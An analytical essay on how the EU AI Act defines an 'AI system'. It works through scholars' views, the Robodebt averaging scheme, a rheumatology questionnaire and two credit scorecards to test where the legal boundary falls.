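In her chapter in Raue and colleagues, Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, recalls telling legislators to use a broad definition because a system's impact matters, not how it operates. She wouldn't care if a lender's system ran on "clockwork and hamsters", so long as people refused a loan get enough explanation to check that nobody violated their rights. A company that uses a simple method should find it easy to defend itself in court. She was also wary of the interests behind narrow definitions, and remembers a Google employee telling a panel that only machine learning algorithms less than a year old were high-risk.

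Bryson is right that a simple method is easier to explain, but a small company still has to pay somebody to document even a simple spreadsheet. She and Meeri Haataja estimated the cost at roughly €80,000 to €200,000 per company. She would have preferred the required care to rise gradually with the risk, which would have eased the problem, but the Act has fixed risk levels. Her view may also have shifted. Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, which summarizes a 2022 essay she wrote for *Wired*, reports that she warned against a definition that is too broad as well as one that is too narrow.

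Dignum and Bryson agree that a system's danger doesn't depend on the technique it uses, but they disagree about whether to include ordinary software. Dignum criticized a definition for including statistical programs that aren't AI, while Bryson was content to include them if they make important decisions about people.

### The spreadsheet and Robodebt

Dignum's argument about outcomes would make much of this dispute unnecessary. She wrote in the 2021 essay that if a system wrongly identifies someone or denies them access to resources, the method doesn't matter, because "it is simply wrong". In 2023 she added that people affected by an error don't care whether it came from a sophisticated algorithm or a simple spreadsheet, and somebody has to correct it either way.

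Australia's Robodebt scheme closely resembles her spreadsheet example. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated system to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The system compared recipients' yearly income in tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight. If they didn't provide further evidence, the system could divide the yearly figure by 26 and treat the result as their income for each fortnight.

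This fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she now earns nothing. Her yearly income is A$13,000, which the formula averages to A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rule), she appears to have received A$200 too much in each of the 13 fortnights. The government then demands A$2,600 that she doesn't owe.

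Hundreds of thousands of people received demands based on averaging. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one of these debts unlawful, and the next year the government promised to repay about A$720 million. In 2023 a public inquiry reported that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the averaging was unlawful.

The case strongly supports Dignum's claim that serious harm doesn't require AI, but it weakens her argument for defining AI by its properties. Officials chose the formula of dividing by 26, and the program infers very little from its input, so a European Robodebt would probably fall outside Article 3(1). It would also fail Dignum's own test of adaptability. The 2021 proposal's list of techniques, which she criticised, might well have covered it and so protected people better, since an average is arguably a "statistical approach" and decisions to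 reclaim benefits were on the high-risk list.

A law could also cover automated decisions, whatever software makes them. Canada has such rules for its public bodies, and a 2022 bill in the United States would have done something similar for large companies. Trincado Castán considers these poor models for the AI Act, which also applies to small firms. That is a fair objection to copying them in full, but rules like Canada's are meant for decisions like those in Robodebt, which was run by a public body. Boone (2025) comes close to this approach in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, where he favours focusing on systems that make predictions, recommendations and decisions.

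### Why AI should have its own law

If a wrong decision is equally wrong whatever produced it, it isn't obvious why a law should cover AI rather than wrong decisions. Oxford Law Blogs' *AI or More?* (2021) began by discussing how to improve the Commission's definition of AI and ended by doubting that the EU should regulate AI as such.

In the 2021 essay, Dignum asks why people worry more about AI's decisions than about those made by people or by throwing dice. AI systems use a lot of data, but so do many other programs. They may be opaque, but no human organisation is fully transparent either. She doesn't settle on a difference that would justify a separate law.

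She replies that outcomes are not enough. The inputs, processes and conditions in which people develop and use a system are "at least as important", and she mentions biased data and environmental impact. She also wants legislators to establish what existing law covers before they add to it, and quotes Muller's remark that AI does not operate in a lawless world.

Robodebt shows why process matters. Existing law applied, but people had been paying the debts for years before a court ruled them unlawful. If an official had been required to check each person's actual fortnightly income first, many of the demands would never have gone out. More paperwork might have achieved less, because the government had already received a legal warning and went ahead anyway.

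Many victims of a bad system never find out that it harmed them. An applicant whom a program wrongly ranks 300th gets the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants. Muller and Schöppl note that people can use their rights only if they know that an AI system affected them, and that its effects often come to light only afterwards. They therefore want checks before, during and after use. Dignum compares such checks to the trials that medicines must pass and to driving licences.

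These are good reasons for checking important software early, but they apply to spreadsheets as well. Her point about existing law, if anything, weakens the case for a new one. The Council of the EU's text comes closer to justifying a law on AI. It says the high-risk requirements address risks "inherent to AI systems", including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Ordinary programs can be biased or inaccurate too, but unpredictability and opacity are more typical of machine learning. Anyone who read Robodebt's formula could have spotted the mistake, but an inspector can't work out whom a neural network will reject from the millions of numbers in it. That justifies extra testing for learned systems, but on the basis of how they were built, which Dignum wanted the law to disregard.

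An AI-specific rule can also cover people whom a rule about outcomes would miss. The Omnibus bans AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies whose systems have other purposes must take "reasonable and adequate" measures against such uses. According to the Council's text, the same conduct may also break criminal law. Prosecutors usually act against someone who has made or shared an image, but the new rule applies to the company that supplies the tool, before anyone has used it.

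Bryson (2025), in *From Definition to Regulation*, defends the final Act without claiming that AI is exceptional. She calls the Act "rock-solid" and explains that it mainly applies ordinary product law to digital products. A builder whose bridge collapses can't blame the supplier's bad concrete, and a software company should likewise answer for the components it uses. She also welcomes the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and covers all software, whether or not it counts as AI. But the directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would do little for someone who has to repay a benefit because of a mistake in a spreadsheet.

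## Deciding whether a particular system is covered

A company that wants to know whether the AI Act applies to its software has to begin with the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide it into seven elements:

1. a machine-based system;
2. a design for operating with "varying levels of autonomy";
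3. possible adaptiveness after deployment;
4. explicit or implicit objectives;
5. inference, from the input, of how to generate outputs;
6. outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
7. possible influence of those outputs on physical or virtual environments.

The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the definition means.

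Five of the elements exclude very little. All software runs on a machine. A system only "may" be adaptive, so one that never changes can still qualify. Its objectives can be explicit or implicit, and the listed outputs are only examples. An output only has to be something that could influence an environment, even a virtual one. Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, points out that simple programs for calculating tax or scheduling appointments can meet the generic elements.

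The autonomy requirement is less demanding than it looks. Recital 12, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs somebody to type in the data still meets the requirement if it then produces the result by itself, as nearly all programs do.

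Rossi, Gennari and colleagues, a group of lawyers and bioengineers in Pisa, found that the answer can also depend on which part of a system one looks at. In *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?*, they tried to classify a robotic leg prosthesis. An operator selects the type of movement, and the device then controls its motor without further instructions. From the wearer's perspective, though, it only reacts to the movements of the remaining limb. The group concluded that each component can have its own level of autonomy, and left open whether the prosthesis as a whole is an AI system.

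If the Court follows the Commission's broad reading of autonomy, that criterion will rarely exclude a system, and most cases will depend on inference. A stricter reading could exclude many tools that act only when someone asks them to.

### What counts as inference

Recital 12 uses "inference" to mean both the process of obtaining outputs, which happens mainly while people use the system, and the capability to derive models or algorithms from data, which matters mainly while developers build it. The first meaning alone would exclude almost no software, since every useful program produces outputs.

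The recital narrows the term by naming techniques. It mentions machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches that infer from encoded knowledge. It also excludes systems that rest on "rules defined solely by natural persons" for carrying out operations automatically. The Commission goes further in its guidelines and describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner":

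- systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up an established calculation, such as a learned model of cloud turbulence that feeds a physics-based weather forecast;
- basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database, ordinary spreadsheet software or a dashboard of average sales;
- classical heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer, such as a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by fixed rules;
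- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

Some of these exclusions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The chess program searches through possible moves, yet the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques. The Commission also suggests that a method's long-established use may be a sign of basic data processing. This is a strange test, because a method doesn't become less harmful as people get used to it.

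The Commission excludes simple prediction systems if a basic statistical learning rule can achieve the same "performance". Rossi and colleagues object that "performance" could mean either accuracy or behaviour, and that the Commission sets no threshold for either. They add that "simple", "basic" and "traditional" have no standard meaning among engineers.

### A questionnaire for rheumatic disease

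Villalobos-Quesada tests the definition on SPIDeRR, a system that uses an online questionnaire to estimate how likely a person with joint or muscle complaints is to have a rheumatic disease. It is not yet in use. She works on the project, so she has a stake in the answer.

SPIDeRR uses logistic regression, a method that gives each answer a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everybody starts at −3, and that morning stiffness adds 1.5, joint pain 1 and fatigue 0.5. A patient with stiffness and joint pain has a total of −0.5, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−total) converts into a probability of about 38%. If the patient also has fatigue, the total rises to 0 and the probability to 50%.

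The researchers chose the questions for their clinical relevance. The training program then calculated the weights from earlier respondents' data, and the weights are now fixed.

SPIDeRR easily meets four of the seven elements. It is software, its explicit objective is to estimate the probability of disease, its output is a prediction, and that prediction can influence a medical record or a patient's decision to see a doctor. It doesn't adapt after deployment, which Villalobos-Quesada counts as a failure to meet the third element. But adaptiveness is optional, as she says, so this can't disqualify the system.

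Whether SPIDeRR is autonomous is less clear. During training, the program calculated the weights itself. In use, SPIDeRR does nothing until a patient or doctor submits the answers, and Villalobos-Quesada judges that it has very little or no autonomy at that stage. Under the Commission's wording, however, it seems to have some autonomy, because it calculates the result from the typed answers by itself.

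Whether there is inference also depends on the phase. SPIDeRR's weights came from data, so there was inference during training. In use, the system only applies a fixed formula that a person could work out by hand. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that an element may be present in one phase and absent in the other. Villalobos-Quesada finds this hard to reconcile with the argument that use should count for more than training because the Act regulates products that people sell or use. She concludes that it is difficult to determine conclusively whether SPIDeRR is an AI system.

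The guidelines exclude systems used to "accelerate and approximate" established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", but commentators interpret this passage differently. Villalobos-Quesada thinks it probably excludes software that speeds up the calculation of a regression, but not regression itself. Rossi and colleagues take it to exclude systems that only perform optimisation, and see no difficulty in the passage. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven find it confusing and consider more than one reading possible. They note that the Commission describes these models as able to infer but as no more than basic data processing, whereas under Recital 12 the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing.

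SPIDeRR probably counts as an AI system. It has weights derived from data, which fits one of the recital's two meanings of inference, and it does more than predict an average because it combines several symptoms. But a court that read the passage on logistic regression as a general exclusion would decide otherwise.

### Four systems under four definitions

The table compares SPIDeRR with a housing program that is an expert system like Dignum's in Lisbon, a spreadsheet that divides a yearly income by 26, as Robodebt did, and a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Where a cell names a person or body, the verdict is theirs. The other verdicts are interpretations of the wording, and a court could disagree.

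| System | White Paper, 2020: data, algorithms and computing power | Dignum's characteristics, 2020: autonomous, statistical, adaptable, interactive | Commission proposal, 2021: list of techniques | Final AI Act, 2024: inference and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDeRR | Yes | Probably not, because it doesn't adapt | Yes, as a statistical approach or machine learning | Uncertain according to Villalobos-Quesada; probably yes |
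| Housing program | No according to Dignum and colleagues; yes if housing records count as "data" | No, because it is neither statistical nor adaptable | Yes, because the list includes expert systems | Uncertain |
| Spreadsheet formula | Yes according to Dignum and colleagues, who thought the wording fitted all software | No | Perhaps, if an average is a statistical approach | Probably not; the European Commission excludes ordinary spreadsheet software |
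| Chatbot | Yes | Yes, if adjusting to a conversation counts as adapting | Yes, as machine learning | Yes; the European Commission gives language models as an example |

Only the chatbot is easy to classify. If a system must have all four of Dignum's characteristics, hers is the narrowest of the definitions and would probably exclude SPIDeRR, even though a wrong estimate from it could lead a sick person to put off seeing a doctor. Excluding SPIDeRR is hard to reconcile with her view that the outcome matters more than the method.

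The housing program is the hardest case under the final Act. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), it is unclear why the guidelines include such approaches, given the exclusions, and at what point one would fall outside the definition.

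Testing whether a program combines rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down would not separate expert systems from ordinary programs. Suppose one rule classes a single parent with a baby as vulnerable, and another gives priority to vulnerable families on low incomes. An expert system can chain the two to put a particular family at the top of the list, but an ordinary program with two "if" statements would do the same, and people wrote all the rules in both.

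The verdict on spreadsheets may not hold for every spreadsheet. If someone typed SPIDeRR's formula into one, it would give every patient the same probability as before. The weights would still have come from data, so the change of software shouldn't change the legal answer. If doctors had chosen the same weights by hand, however, the formula would rest on human rules and probably fall outside the Act.

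### How a bank could avoid the definition

Poretschkin describes a more realistic version of this problem. He sorts data-driven systems into levels according to how much the data shape them. At level 0, people specify everything. At level 1, people fix the form of the calculation and the data supply only the numbers, as in SPIDeRR. At level 2, the data determine which of several prepared alternatives is used. At level 3, they determine the structure of the decision, and at level 4, where he places language models, they also determine the features the system works with. He thinks level 0 is clearly outside the Act and levels 3 and 4 are clearly inside it, while levels 1 and 2 are in doubt.

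He then built two credit scorecards from the same 150,000 borrower records. Both use logistic regression, but a program chose the income bands and variables for the first, while people chose them by hand for the second. The first therefore reaches level 3 and the second only level 1.

The two cards work almost equally well. They reach 0.852 and 0.850 on a common measure of how well a score separates people who default from those who don't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A borrower who was once 30 to 59 days late with a payment loses 13 points on one card and 14 on the other. Many applicants would probably get the same decision with either card, though similar scores don't guarantee this for everyone.

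If level 1 is outside the Act, a bank can leave the Act's scope by having staff redraw the bands and choose the variables. Poretschkin writes that fully overruling the program's bands "destroys the capability to infer". Merging two similar bands would not be enough.

This weakens Dignum's case for defining AI by its properties, because the 2021 list of techniques would have covered both scorecards, while the vaguer final wording may cover only one.

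She could fairly reply that inference is the wrong property to test for. The two scorecards behave in much the same way and differ in how people made them. Article 3(1) names no techniques, as she advised, but anyone applying it has to ask which techniques the developers used, because Recital 12 and the guidelines explain inference in terms of techniques. A definition based on what a system does to people would treat the two scorecards alike.

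Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, raise the same worry about COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether an offender will commit another crime. They argue that technically simple software can have high-risk outcomes, and that excluding it would let developers choose a design to avoid the law, especially by putting the results of machine learning into a rule-based program. They suggest looking for "limited controllability" instead of technical complexity. That test would cover a neural network whose makers can't predict its answers, but it might still miss Robodebt, because officials could read and change the formula at any time.

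### What a regulator should look at

Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, think Article 3(1) is hard to apply because it defines the law's scope without specifying which parts of a system regulators should examine. It also relies on features that may change as technology develops, which they compare to defining an octopus by its colour instead of its three hearts. They propose examining three parts that they believe every AI system has: a decision model, data and an interface. They developed the scheme from five interviews, a review of more than twenty position papers and other documents, and their own experience.

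For SPIDeRR, the decision model would include the weights and any cut-off between "low risk" and "high risk". The data would include the patients' answers, and the interface would be the screen where patients read the result. Any of these can go wrong separately. Accurate weights are little use if the cut-off is too high, or if a patient mistakes a 38% probability for a diagnosis.

This is a good checklist for inspecting a system, but it doesn't reliably identify AI, because a tax program also has a calculation, data and a screen. Tomić and Štimac also treat "infers" as little more than using input, which makes the Act's definition look broader than it is. They expect a clearer focus to reduce the burden on companies, but they don't measure the effect.

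The courts have given little help so far. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identifies two cases at the Court of Justice, both from the Sofia District Court, as the first to invoke the Act. Smith thinks neither can yet succeed under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

In the first, a telecoms company is suing a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025), the customer argues that Article 86 applies to how the company automatically calculates fees. If the program only multiplies usage by a tariff, it is probably basic data processing and outside the definition.

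The second case is a dispute between two insurers, in which an expert used software to simulate a road accident. The Bulgarian court asks whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" can be high-risk when it helps an expert prepare a report for a judge. Because of the "or", this wording leaves open whether the program is an AI system at all. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, suggests that on a literal reading such software isn't high-risk, because the expert is not a judicial authority. The Court could answer on that ground without interpreting Article 3(1).

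Some national authorities, including the Dutch, have issued their own guidance, and Villalobos-Quesada warns that countries may apply the definition differently. She cites a Dutch organisation's advice to "err on the side of caution", and reports that her research group has already seen overly cautious interpretations of the definition. For SPIDeRR, caution would mean preparing to document a formula as AI, even though a doctor could calculate it by hand.
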